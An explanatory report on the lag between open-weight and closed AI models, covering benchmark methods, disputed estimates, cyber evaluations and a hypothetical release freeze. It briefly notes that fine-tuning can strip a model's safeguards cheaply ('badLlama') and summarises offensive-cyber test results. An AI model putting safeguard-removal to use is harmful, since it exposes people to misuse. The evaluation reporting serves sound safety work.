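# How far open-weight AI models trail closed ones, and what a freeze on new releases would change

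## Open weights, closed models and the idea of a release freeze

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights, the numbers it learns in training, anyone can download. Anyone with enough hardware can then run the model without its developer's help. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, so other people can use the model only through an app or a programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests to the developer's computers. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on closed models. Kimi, GLM, Qwen and DeepSeek are families of open-weight models from Chinese companies. In early 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four months on average, according to *Open-weight models*, a page of measurements by the research group Epoch AI.

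A release freeze is a halt to the publishing of new weights. Models that people have already downloaded would stay where they are.

### What weights are

A language model works on text that software has cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, multiplies and adds those numbers with its weights through many layers, and produces a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Before training, the weights are random and the output is gibberish. During training, the developer runs the model over enormous amounts of text, compares its predictions with the tokens that actually came next, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. The developer then trains the model further on example conversations and on tasks whose results a person or a program can score.

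The developer ends up with a very large file of numbers, which takes almost no resources to copy. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) stresses that producing those numbers takes great resources.

Open weights can be easy to store but too large to run on a home computer. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). At one byte per weight, they take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on an external hard drive but far exceeds a home computer's working memory. The model has a "mixture-of-experts" design, in which a small routing component chooses the blocks of weights that process each token, so it uses only about 104 billion weights at each step. This reduces the amount of calculation, but the machine still has to keep all the weights where it can read them quickly.

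Smaller models need less hardware. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes an 816-billion-weight model running on two Apple desktop computers with a combined terabyte of memory. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B has 27 billion weights, few enough to run on a single high-end graphics card. Anyone can download the leading open-weight models, but running the largest requires owning or renting servers.

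### What a downloader can do and a customer cannot

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it on a private machine, even offline, without the developer seeing the prompts or answers. No one can raise the price, retire the version or close the account. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond DeepSeek* that running a model this way lets anyone from "bedroom tinkerers" to global firms keep control of their data.

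Researchers who download a model's weights can also study its internal workings. They can record the numbers the model computes while producing an answer, change some of them and observe how the answer changes. Customers of a closed model see only the text they send and the text they get back.

The third freedom is fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, which is far cheaper than training one from scratch. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024), in *Open-Access AI*, give the example of an engineer who retrains a general model on Stephen Sondheim's lyrics so that it writes in his style. Fine-tuning can also remove a model's safeguards. The same article mentions "badLlama", a version of Meta's Llama model without them, and puts the cost of removing such safeguards at under $200. Some closed developers offer fine-tuning too, but on their own terms. In 2024, OpenAI's customers could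 fine-tune its models only through the API, and OpenAI stored the data on its own servers and forbade certain kinds of material.

Finally, a downloader can pass the model on, changed or unchanged. Most of this traffic runs through Hugging Face, a website where developers post models for others to download. 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026), a Chinese news report on the site's autumn review, counts more than three million public models. More than 170,000 models are built on Alibaba's Qwen alone.

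Licences set legal limits on these freedoms. Alibaba released Qwen3, and DeepSeek released R1, under standard licences that allow broad use, modification and redistribution. Meta wrote its own licence for Muse Spark Open. According to Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, products must display the words "Built with Muse", users must accept a usage policy, and a company with revenue above $20 million a month needs a separate agreement before it deploys the model in a product. Lambert expects many users to ignore the licence and Meta to pursue only flagrant violations. Once someone has downloaded the weights, the developer has no technical means of enforcing the licence.

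Many people use open-weight models without downloading them, through cloud companies that host the weights and sell access. These customers are in much the same position as customers of a closed model, except that if their host raises its prices or shuts down, another company can offer the identical model.

### Open weights are not open source

News reports often call these models "open source", usually wrongly. Open-source software is software that anyone may use, study, change and share, with the source code available so that they can. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the standard definition, sets ten conditions. Nobel and colleagues checked Meta's Llama 3.2 against them. The licence shut out companies with more than 700 million monthly users and prohibited a list of uses, neither of which the definition allows. Meta could have fixed those problems by rewriting the licence.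 The lack of training data was more serious, because without it nobody outside Meta could retrain the model or rebuild it on a different design.

The OSI has since written a separate definition for AI systems. It requires a data recipe, meaning enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a comparable system, but not the full dataset. Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, defended this compromise on its blog because sharing whole datasets is often impractical. In Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), an analysis of sixteen notable open releases found that none supplied a data recipe. Half of the ten most-used models in the report carry an OSI-approved licence, but the OSI's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* warns that this does not make them open source AI. Mozilla points to a Swiss public consortium that released its model's weights, data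 and training code together, but such full openness is rare among the models that compete near the top.

The missing data matters for a freeze because it affects how far people could improve old models once new ones stopped coming. Old weights can evidently serve as a base for better models, at least for groups with resources like Moonshot AI's. Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as the earlier Kimi K3 with much more training, and reports gains in every area. Kimi K3 was an open-weight model, so others had the same starting point, but they did not have Moonshot's computing power or its large collection of training tasks. Nobel and colleagues' 2024 claim that users of open weights depend on the original developer for any substantial advance now looks too strong. They made that claim because they thought no engineer outside Meta, however brilliant, could have turned Llama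 2 into Llama 3.

### Who publishes leading weights

As of early December 2026, the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) placed Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December, and Ergo, a new model from Amazon, 177 days behind. The French company Mistral had announced Mistral Large 4 by mid-October, and The Next Web reported the release of the weights later that month.

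| Publisher | Country | Recent open-weight model | Weights available | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi K3.1 Pro | by 5 November 2026 | TechNode |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | China | GLM-5.3 | August 2026 | Lambert |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen3.8-27B | August 2026 | 凤凰网 |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | by October 2026 | Lambert |
| Meta | United States | Muse Spark Open | October 2026 | Meta |
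| Amazon | United States | Ergo | by 3 December 2026 | Raschka |
| Mistral | France | Mistral Large 4 | late October 2026 | The Next Web |

The Chinese lead was even wider in early autumn. Lambert estimated that without Muse Spark Open and Beam, which the American company Reflection announced in the same week, more than twenty Chinese open-weight models would have outranked the best Western one. Muse Spark Open ranked below GLM-5.3, released in August, and Kimi K3, released in July. Use follows a similar pattern. OpenRouter passes customers' requests on to many different models, and Mozilla found that of the ten models that handled the most text there in August 2026, eight were open-weight and seven of those were Chinese. These figures cover only OpenRouter's traffic, however, and no one can count what people run on their own machines.

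Meta's Llama, for years the best-known open-weight family, has dropped out of this group. Meta released the first version to researchers in February 2023, and within about a week someone leaked the weights on the message board 4chan. Later versions came with licences for commercial use, and by early 2026 the family had reached 1.2 billion downloads, according to VentureBeat. The last release, Llama 4, came out in April 2025 to a mixed reception. A year later Meta released Muse Spark as a closed model and told VentureBeat that the current Llama models would remain available, but did not say whether it would release new ones. Meta has since returned to open weights under the Muse name, first with the 30-billion-weight Muse Glimmer and then, in October 2026, with the far larger Muse Spark Open. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that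 Meta means to keep its more advanced Muse Wonder proprietary. Llama's situation therefore resembles a release freeze on a small scale, since the family has no new versions but many copies are still in use.

### What a release freeze is

In this report, a release freeze means that developers publish no new model weights after a given date. Existing weights stay in circulation, and developers can still train closed models and sell access to them. For example, Moonshot AI first offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own apps and API, on 23 October 2026 according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026), and put the weights on Hugging Face about two weeks later. A freeze would have prevented only the second step. A strict freeze would also bar people from publishing fine-tuned versions of existing models, since these are new weights too, but private fine-tuning would continue.

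A freeze is easily confused with harsher measures. A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own servers could keep using it under a freeze, but would have to switch it off under a ban on using existing weights. A pause in training would prevent the next generation of models, open or closed, from being built. A halt to closed-model releases would hold back the new systems that paying customers now expect every few months. A government might combine several of these measures, but their effects differ, and an argument for one often doesn't support another.

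The idea of a release freeze usually comes up in the context of a war between the United States and China, probably because every publisher in the table except Mistral is American or Chinese. A company with a closed model can try to shut out an enemy by closing accounts, but published weights are available to the enemy on the same terms as to everyone else. A licence is poor protection. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's models were used in Chinese military work although the licence forbade it. War would also weaken some of companies' reasons for publishing weights, such as standing among foreign researchers and customers abroad. Mozilla records that Washington has debated a ban in peacetime and decided against it. Beijing has so far supported open-weight development, but Meinhardt and colleagues see no guarantee that this will last.

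A freeze would not be certain even in a war. Either government might want its companies to keep releasing models so that neutral countries build on those and not on its rival's. One country might also stop without the other. The strongest open-weight models would keep appearing if only American companies stopped, while a freeze by Chinese companies alone would leave the rest of the world to fall back on Meta, Amazon and Mistral.

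Any freeze would leave the old weights available, so its harms and benefits cannot be judged by what open-weight models can do today. They depend on what would change, and for whom, if new weights stopped appearing.

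## How the lag is measured and how long it is now

Researchers measure the lag by scoring open-weight and closed models on the same scale, then counting the time between an open-weight model's release and the release of the first closed model that scored at least as high. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), an online tracker, uses this method. DeepSeek published the weights of V4 Pro on 24 April 2026. The tracker pairs it with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic had released on 17 February, so the lag was 66 days, or 2.2 months.

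That figure is the lag at release. The current lag runs from the same date T to today, so it grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open-weight model. The capability gap is the best closed model's score minus the best open-weight model's score on the same day. In mid-June 2026, the tracker's best open-weight model was GLM-5.2, with 51 points on an index of general ability. It had matched GPT-5.4 after a lag of 3.4 months, but by then the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, had 60 points, so the capability gap was nine points. A short lag when closed models are improving quickly can mean a larger capability gap than a long lag when they are improving slowly.

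All the measurements below use the public frontier, the closed models available to customers, and leave out stronger models that laboratories have not released.

### Putting every model on one scale

The simplest score would be the percentage a model gets right on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks. But a given benchmark separates only the models in the middle of its range, because weaker models all score near zero and stronger ones all score near 100%. Most benchmarks become too easy within years or even months. Developers also test their models on different benchmarks, which makes direct comparison harder.

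*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) deals with both problems by combining 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It adapts item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who took different exams. If enough students have taken two of the exams, their results show which is harder, and an examiner can place everyone on one scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses this approach and draws on 41 benchmarks (Epoch AI, *Overview*).

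The ECI assigns each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. Epoch AI's *Methodology* relates them as follows:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. In Epoch's example, ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, both have a difficulty of 145.4 points, but their slopes are 0.21 and 0.08. To go from 20% to 80%, a model must gain about 13 points of capability on ARC-AGI but about 35 on WeirdML.

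The formula also converts a capability gap into a difference in benchmark scores. Suppose an open-weight model scores 50% on a benchmark and a closed model is eight points more capable. The closed model should score about 84% if the slope is 0.21, and about 65% if it is 0.08.

Epoch's software estimates capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from benchmark scores alone, without using release dates, companies or computing power. It then rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. ECI values are meaningful only when compared with one another. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, when the index was new, a gain of five points roughly corresponded to a doubling in the length of the tasks a model could complete.

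The estimates are fairly rough. In Epoch AI's data from late May 2026, the open-weight Kimi K2.6 scores 151.6 points, with a 90% interval from 148.4 to 159.3. The closed GPT-5.5 Pro scores 159.4, with an interval from 155.8 to 167.5. The central estimates are 7.8 points apart, but the intervals overlap.

A single number also hides differences between kinds of ability. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their overall scores predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involved images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on the image benchmark. An open-weight model can therefore equal a closed one on the index and still be a poor substitute for some jobs. Developers can also train their models towards well-known benchmarks, which inflates their scores on the index.

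Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, publishes two general scores. Its Intelligence Index is a weighted average of results on current tests. Version 5.0.1, described in *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, has nine tests in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general. The tests change between versions, so scores from different versions are hard to compare. The Progress Index is an item response estimate like the ECI, according to Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends*. Its scale stays consistent over time, which makes it better suited to measuring a lag.

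### The lag on 3 December 2026

Raschka used the Progress Index to assign dates to the leading open-weight models from China and the United States. On the day of the analysis, Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score of any model, at 368 points.

| Open-weight model | Score | Closed model that had reached this level | Lag at release | Current lag on 3 December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 337 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 64 days (4 November) | 93 days |
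| Amazon Ergo | 323 | Claude Fable 5 | 175 days (1 December) | 177 days |

K3.1 Pro's lag is counted from 1 September, 64 days before 4 November. That date is fixed. Another 29 days had passed by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days even though K3.1 Pro had not become any worse. Its capability gap that day was 31 points (368 − 337). If Fable 5.2 had scored 400 instead of 368, the gap would have been 63 points, but the lag would still have been 93 days.

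The current lag rises steadily and drops whenever a better open-weight model comes out. Moonshot's previous flagship, Kimi K3, was 95 days behind when its weights came out in the summer of 2026, and about six months behind by early November. Then Moonshot released K3.1 Pro, and the lag of its best open-weight model fell to 64 days.

The lag grows between open-weight releases, so its average over all days is longer than its average over release days. Suppose a new leading open-weight model came out every 90 days and was always 64 days behind when released. The lag would climb from 64 to 154 days, then drop back to 64 with the next release, averaging 109 days overall. Both 64 and 109 would be correct averages, but users would need the larger one to know how old the best available open-weight abilities typically are.

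Raschka bases the statement that the Chinese and American open-weight leaders are about three months apart on the 84-day difference between the two rows. This is the time between the closed models they matched, Fable 5 in June and Fable 5.1 in September, not the time American developers need to match a Chinese open-weight model. Ergo came out only 27 days after K3.1 Pro but scored 14 points lower, so as of 3 December no American developer had published an equal to K3.1 Pro.

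### Other general estimates

Epoch AI has published three estimates of the lag. For a 2024 report, its researchers compared models on separate benchmarks and by the computing power used to train them. The lead researcher, Ben Cottier, told TIME that the best open model was on par with closed ones "but with a lag of about one year". The later two estimates use the ECI. In October 2025, Epoch AI plotted the best open-weight score over time and the best score of any model, then averaged the horizontal distance between the two lines. In May 2026, it calculated the lag as it stood on each day since 1 January and averaged the results.

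*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), published by the research firm SemiAnalysis, divides the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning and agentic work, in which models carry out long tasks with tools. It uses different benchmarks for each era and measures how long open-weight models took to match that era's first closed model. Mozilla fitted trends to data from METR, a research group that measures a model's ability by how long a human would need for tasks at which the model succeeds half the time.

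| Estimate | Score | What the figure describes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 (reported by TIME) | Separate benchmarks | Wait for an open model to match a closed one | About 12 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | ECI | Average across score levels since January 2023 | 3.5 months (90% interval 1.1 to 5.3); 7 points (0 to 14) |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | ECI | Average across days, January to May 2026 | 4 months; 8 points (7 to 11) |
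| *How far behind is open-source AI?*, June 2026 | Intelligence Index v4.1 | Lag at release of each new open-weight leader | From 9.8 months (DeepSeek V3) to 2.2 (DeepSeek V4 Pro) |
| Cloutier and colleagues, August 2026 | Own set of tests for each era | Time to match an early closed model of the era | 8.5 months (reasoning); 4.8 or 6 (agentic) |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | METR task lengths | Distance between fitted trends | 4.4 months |
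| Raschka, December 2026 | Progress Index | Current lag of the best open-weight model | 93 days, or about 3 months |

Epoch rounded its October 2025 result to three months in the headline. Apart from the 2024 report and the tracker's early entries, most of these figures are between two and six months.

### Why the estimates differ

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B on 23 July 2024, and estimates of its lag range from zero to more than a year, depending on the method. TIME, citing Epoch AI's 2024 work, reported that it matched the first version of GPT-4 about 16 months after GPT-4's release. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis of WeirdML results, also found a lag of more than a year. Raschka puts the lag at 71 days. In its October 2025 estimate, Epoch AI found no lag, because it rated the model level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model when Llama 3.1 405B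 was released.

The first two figures measure the time from GPT-4, an old closed model, to the first open-weight model that matched it. Raschka starts from the open-weight model and looks back for the first closed model at its level. Counting back 71 days leads to 13 May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o. A new open-weight leader usually passes many levels at once, but closed models reached the lower levels long before the higher ones. The lag is therefore longest for the lowest of these levels and shortest for the highest. Raschka and the tracker always use the highest level to calculate the lag at release.

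Epoch's October 2025 figure of zero lag comes from its rule for deciding when two scores match. Llama 3.1 405B scored 128 in Epoch's data and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130, but the difference was not statistically significant, so Epoch counted them as equal. It applied a similar rule in May 2026. Epoch recalculated the index many times, each time from a random resample of the benchmark scores, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it beat an earlier closed leader in at least 5% of the recalculations. This rule is generous. Under a stricter rule that the open-weight model's central estimate must be higher, Epoch's average lag rises from four months to six.

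A lag of six months also fits the capability gap better than four months does. Epoch compares its average gap of eight points to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. Points do not convert neatly into months because new models arrive unevenly, but four months still looks like a low estimate for the period Epoch studied.

The choice of benchmarks can make an even larger difference. The tracker matches DeepSeek V3, released on 26 December 2024, with Claude 3 Opus, which gives a lag of 9.8 months. In Epoch AI's October 2025 data, V3 scores above every closed model released before OpenAI's first o1 models on 12 September 2024, so the same formula gives a lag of 105 days, or 3.5 months. The tracker scores old models on a recent version of the Intelligence Index, whose tests are too hard to separate early models well. According to the tracker's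 notes, the ranking of 2023 models is noisy, and its author removed one small model, Solar Mini, because the index had placed it above clearly stronger rivals. The same problem may partly explain V3's 9.8-month lag.

Raschka puts DeepSeek's R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, 130 days behind at its release in January 2025, counting from the first o1 models. Cloutier and colleagues count from the same o1 release, but R1 fell 12.1 points short on their tests, and DeepSeek closed the gap only with its May 2025 update, after 8.5 months. More recently, Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on Cloutier and colleagues' agentic tests, but on the Progress Index it only matched a closed model from the spring. They say they still prefer Fable 5 for their daily work. Specialised tests can give longer lags than general ones. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated a lag of six to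 seven months for cyber skills. Open-weight models also tend to do worse on private benchmarks.

Some estimates also miss important models. Epoch assigns an ECI score only to models with at least four benchmark results, and its May 2026 data had no score for DeepSeek V4 Pro, the model with the shortest lag in the tracker. If V4 Pro is better than the open-weight models that have scores, its absence makes the lag look longer than it is.

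Mozilla's figure depends less on any one release. In its fitted trends, the best closed models handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open-weight ones, and the task length for closed models doubles every 5.5 months. The gap is therefore about 0.8 doublings, or 4.4 months. But Mozilla describes its calculation as a simplified reproduction, and a smooth trend cannot show the sudden drops that follow a release. On 1 September 2026, Mozilla found a capability gap of five ECI points, against Epoch's average of eight. By Raschka's dates, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 the same day, and Mozilla's comparison still used Fable 5.

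### Whether the lag is shrinking

Most of the drop in the table, from a year in 2024 to three months at the end of 2026, comes from the change of method. Epoch's October 2025 average goes back to January 2023, so it covers the same models that had produced the earlier figure of a year. It includes the wait of about 14 months before an open-weight model, DeepSeek-V2, matched GPT-4. The average is much lower than a year because it also includes capability levels that open-weight models reached quickly. Between Epoch's two ECI estimates, the lag rose slightly, from 3.5 to 4 months, but the later figure is well within the earlier one's margin of error.

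Cloutier and colleagues make the strongest case that the lag is shrinking. They argue that open-weight models take half as long to catch up in each new era. They treat Claude Opus 4.5 as the first model of the agentic era, and Kimi K2.6 passed it after 4.8 months, compared with 8.5 months in the reasoning era. However, three eras provide only two comparisons, and one of them depends on the choice of Opus 4.5 as the starting point. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 came out within three weeks of Opus 4.5 and scored higher on their tests. Open-weight models took six months to match it, a reduction of less than a third from the reasoning era. A developer that matches an era's first model also remains behind the frontier if closed companies have kept improving their models. Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 by the time Kimi K2.6 appeared.

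Raschka puts the lag at release at 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in 2025, and then 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for K3.1 Pro in 2026. Four selected flagship models are too few to establish a trend, but the evidence fits a lag of a few months that has gone up and down since 2024 better than it fits a steady fall.

When models improve faster, the same lag in months means a larger gap in ability. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best ECI score has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. A model four months behind therefore trails by more ECI points now than it would have in 2023.

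Some people have extrapolated the apparent decline to estimate when the lag would reach zero. Dborin (2026), a founder of the AI company Doubleword, did this in *Prediction* around June, using the Intelligence Index. The lag on that index had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and a straight line through the data reached zero around 3 December 2026. Dborin did not believe the result and repeated the analysis on 18 separate measures from Artificial Analysis. The average lag was almost flat, at just under five months. The lag had fallen from 15 months to one or two on coding but had grown moderately on most of the other measures, so much of the decline in the index came from coding.

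Raschka happened to publish the figures for K3.1 Pro on the day the line was due to reach zero. They showed a lag of 93 days on the Progress Index. The forecast used a different index, but a 31-point deficit to Fable 5.2 leaves little doubt that the forecast failed. The closest match to the predicted model was Amazon's Ergo, which came out two days before the forecast date with a lag of 175 days.

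Mozilla's figures lead to a similar forecast if taken literally. In its fit, the task length doubles every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. At those rates, open-weight models would close the gap of 0.8 doublings in about eleven months, in the summer of 2027, and then pull further ahead every month. The data give no reason to expect them to pull ahead, especially if they have been catching up partly by copying closed ones.

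Cloutier and colleagues give a reason to expect such lines to fail. They describe a cycle in which a closed laboratory finds a new way to improve its models and jumps ahead, then competitors work out the method and reproduce it, sometimes with the help of distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. The lag shrinks while they catch up and grows again with the next discovery. A line fitted to the catching-up phase will always reach zero eventually, but it can't be used to predict when the next jump will come. By Epoch's measure, the lag had already reached zero once, when Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. Open-weight developers fell behind again seven weeks later, when OpenAI released its first o1 models.

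## Why the lag changes with the test and with the frontier chosen

On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, its V4 Pro model was about two months behind the best closed models when it came out in April 2026. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, then ran its own tests and put the lag at about eight months (CAISI, 2026). Both results can be right, because open-weight models are further behind on some tests than on others. The lag also depends on which closed models count as the frontier, and developers do not release some of their best models.

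### Public and private benchmarks

Developers who are training models can read the questions in a public benchmark, but the owner of a private benchmark keeps them secret. In a comparison from around May 2026, the best open-weight models were four to six months behind on nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on eight private ones. On both kinds, the lag was shortest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since.

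The researchers set a threshold at every five percentage points on most of the benchmarks. For each threshold, they measured the time between the first closed model crossing it and the first open-weight model doing so. R1, for example, crossed several thresholds 4.3 months after OpenAI's o1-preview. The results include about 110 such measurements. Because the method also counts the lower thresholds that a model crosses, it gives longer lags than Raschka's. The difference between the public and private results is therefore more informative than either figure alone.

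Training on the test questions could produce this difference. Public questions and answers from the web end up in training text unless the developer filters them out, and a model trained on an answer can repeat it without being able to solve a similar problem. Developers can also train a model on tasks that closely imitate a public benchmark, which Cloutier and colleagues describe as an easy way to raise a score. The model does learn something from these tasks, but the skill may not carry over to other work. In both cases the model crosses a threshold earlier than its general ability would allow, so the measured lag is too short.

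Closed developers can do all this too, so it shortens the lag only if open-weight developers do more of it or gain more from it. The researchers think open-weight developers do, because large closed companies have more varied data, more feedback from paying customers and less need to impress people with benchmark scores. They suspect that the lag on real work is longer still, but call this speculation.

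Several other things could make the private lag look too long:

- All three of the benchmarks classed as reasoning tests were private, so some of the difference may come from the skill and not from the secrecy.
- People who run private tests on Chinese models often use outside hosting companies that promise not to store the questions. A faulty set-up at the host can lower the model's score.
- OpenAI had access to some material from FrontierMath, a private mathematics benchmark, and closed developers may have seen ARC-AGI questions when testers sent them through an API.

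Another problem is that some models haven't been tested. One critic pointed out that METR had last tested a Chinese model in November 2025, and that V4 Pro had no official score on ARC-AGI-2, the harder successor to ARC-AGI. The researchers had tried to discard any threshold that an untested model would probably have crossed first. They left most of these decisions to Claude Opus 4.7 and overruled it only to keep more measurements. They agreed that an official score of around 40% for V4 Pro would add several lags, some of about five months and others of eight or nine, and could change the result.

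CAISI's coding tests show how hard it is to tell the explanations apart. On the public SWE-Bench Verified, in which models fix reported faults in real software, V4 Pro scored 74% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 79%. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite a program in another language, they scored 44% and 60%. The open-weight model did much worse on the private test, which it could not have trained on. But GPT-5.4 mini, a small closed model from OpenAI, scored 73% and 41%, almost the same as V4 Pro. Either GPT-5.4 mini was also tuned too closely to public tests, or PortBench is better at separating strong models from weaker ones.

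### Mathematics, software and the dispute over DeepSeek V4

Open-weight models tend to be closest to the frontier in mathematics and science questions and furthest behind in long technical tasks. When CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, the model scored 93% on a set of advanced high-school mathematics problems, slightly above GPT-5, and was within a percentage point of GPT-5 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge. On Cybench, a set of security challenges, it scored 40%, compared with 74% for GPT-5 and 47% for Claude Opus 4, which was then about six months old. Mathematics scores above 90% may hide a difference in ability because they are so close to the maximum, but the Cybench scores are low enough to show a difference in cyber ability.

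CAISI evaluated V4 Pro on nine benchmarks covering cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It chose the benchmarks before seeing the results. It combined the scores using a version of item response theory, in which every 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a given task. V4 Pro scored 800 points, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. CAISI judged V4 Pro similar to GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

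Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, objected that three benchmarks account for most of the difference. CAISI had run only part of its cyber benchmark on V4 Pro and estimated the rest. PortBench is private, so outsiders can't check it. CAISI also scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public leaderboard. They noted that the ECI had shown a lag of roughly three to seven months since R1.

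They are right about how much these benchmarks matter. CAISI weighted each area equally and split that weight equally among the area's benchmarks. Cyber and abstract reasoning had one benchmark each and software engineering had two, so the three disputed benchmarks carried half the total weight. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on four of the other six, but several of those six are too easy to separate strong models, nearly all of which score above 90%. The complaint about ARC-AGI-2 is also weaker than it looks, because CAISI's scoring lowered the closed models' results too. Opus 4.6 got 63% from CAISI and about 69% on the official measure.

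Brand and Lambert's other objection applies to the ECI too. Both CAISI and Epoch AI test models with simple software that lets the model type commands until it uses up its token allowance. Developers train their models to work inside more elaborate programs, such as Claude Code, which help the models plan and use tools. A fair comparison would give every model the program and instructions that suit it best. It isn't clear whether this would favour open-weight or closed models, and the two writers disagree. Brand thinks open-weight models are closer to the frontier in practice than Lambert does.

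DeepSeek acknowledged a larger lag than its chosen benchmarks suggested. *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, quotes the company's technical paper, which put the lag at "approximately 3 to 6 months".

### Cyber skills

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured models' cyber skills since 2023. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) compares V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 with earlier closed models on two kinds of test.

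The narrow tasks each test one skill, such as finding a weakness in a website or working out what a program does without its source code. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 tasks, which ranged in difficulty from those for technically minded beginners to those for experts with more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were released four months earlier. V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was released five months before it.

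The other kind, a cyber range, is a simulated computer network that the model must attack on its own. One range, "The Last Ones," has about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path that AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was not among the best closed models at cyber tasks even when new.

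AISI therefore reported a lag of four to seven months, compared with six to ten for models released between January and September 2025. It puts less weight on the cyber ranges, because it has only a few of them and because a model may get stuck through poor planning rather than a lack of cyber skill. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. V4 Pro's lag varies widely across these and other tests.

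| Test of DeepSeek V4 Pro | Closed model at a similar level | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's reported benchmarks, according to CAISI | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 | About 2 months |
| Intelligence Index, in the online tracker | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 months |
| DeepSeek's own judgement, quoted by CFR | GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 to 6 months |
| AISI's narrow cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
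| AISI's "The Last Ones" | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
| CAISI's nine benchmarks | GPT-5 | About 8 months |

An open-weight model can lag less in cyber than it does overall. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated that model's overall ability as similar to that of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, but its cyber ability as similar to that of Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. Long lags also occur outside cyber. In September 2026, Epoch AI found a lag of about seven months on a visual test about photos of IKEA furniture assembly.

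Kimi K3, from July 2026, is the clearest case of a model that was near the frontier on general tests but far behind it on cyber. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks, and K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. scaling01 (2026) noted in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that none of the 35 tested cyber skills and 24 tested vision or agentic work. The same article put K3 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on a preliminary estimate of K3's ECI score.

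The UK and US institutes tested K3 together on "The Last Ones" and ExploitBench shortly before Moonshot released the weights (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). ExploitBench tests whether a model can build attacks from 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in Chrome. A model earns partial credit for progress such as crashing the program. Full success means being able to run any code on the target.

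| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | Not given as an average |
| Full success on ExploitBench | Not given | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in "The Last Ones" | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

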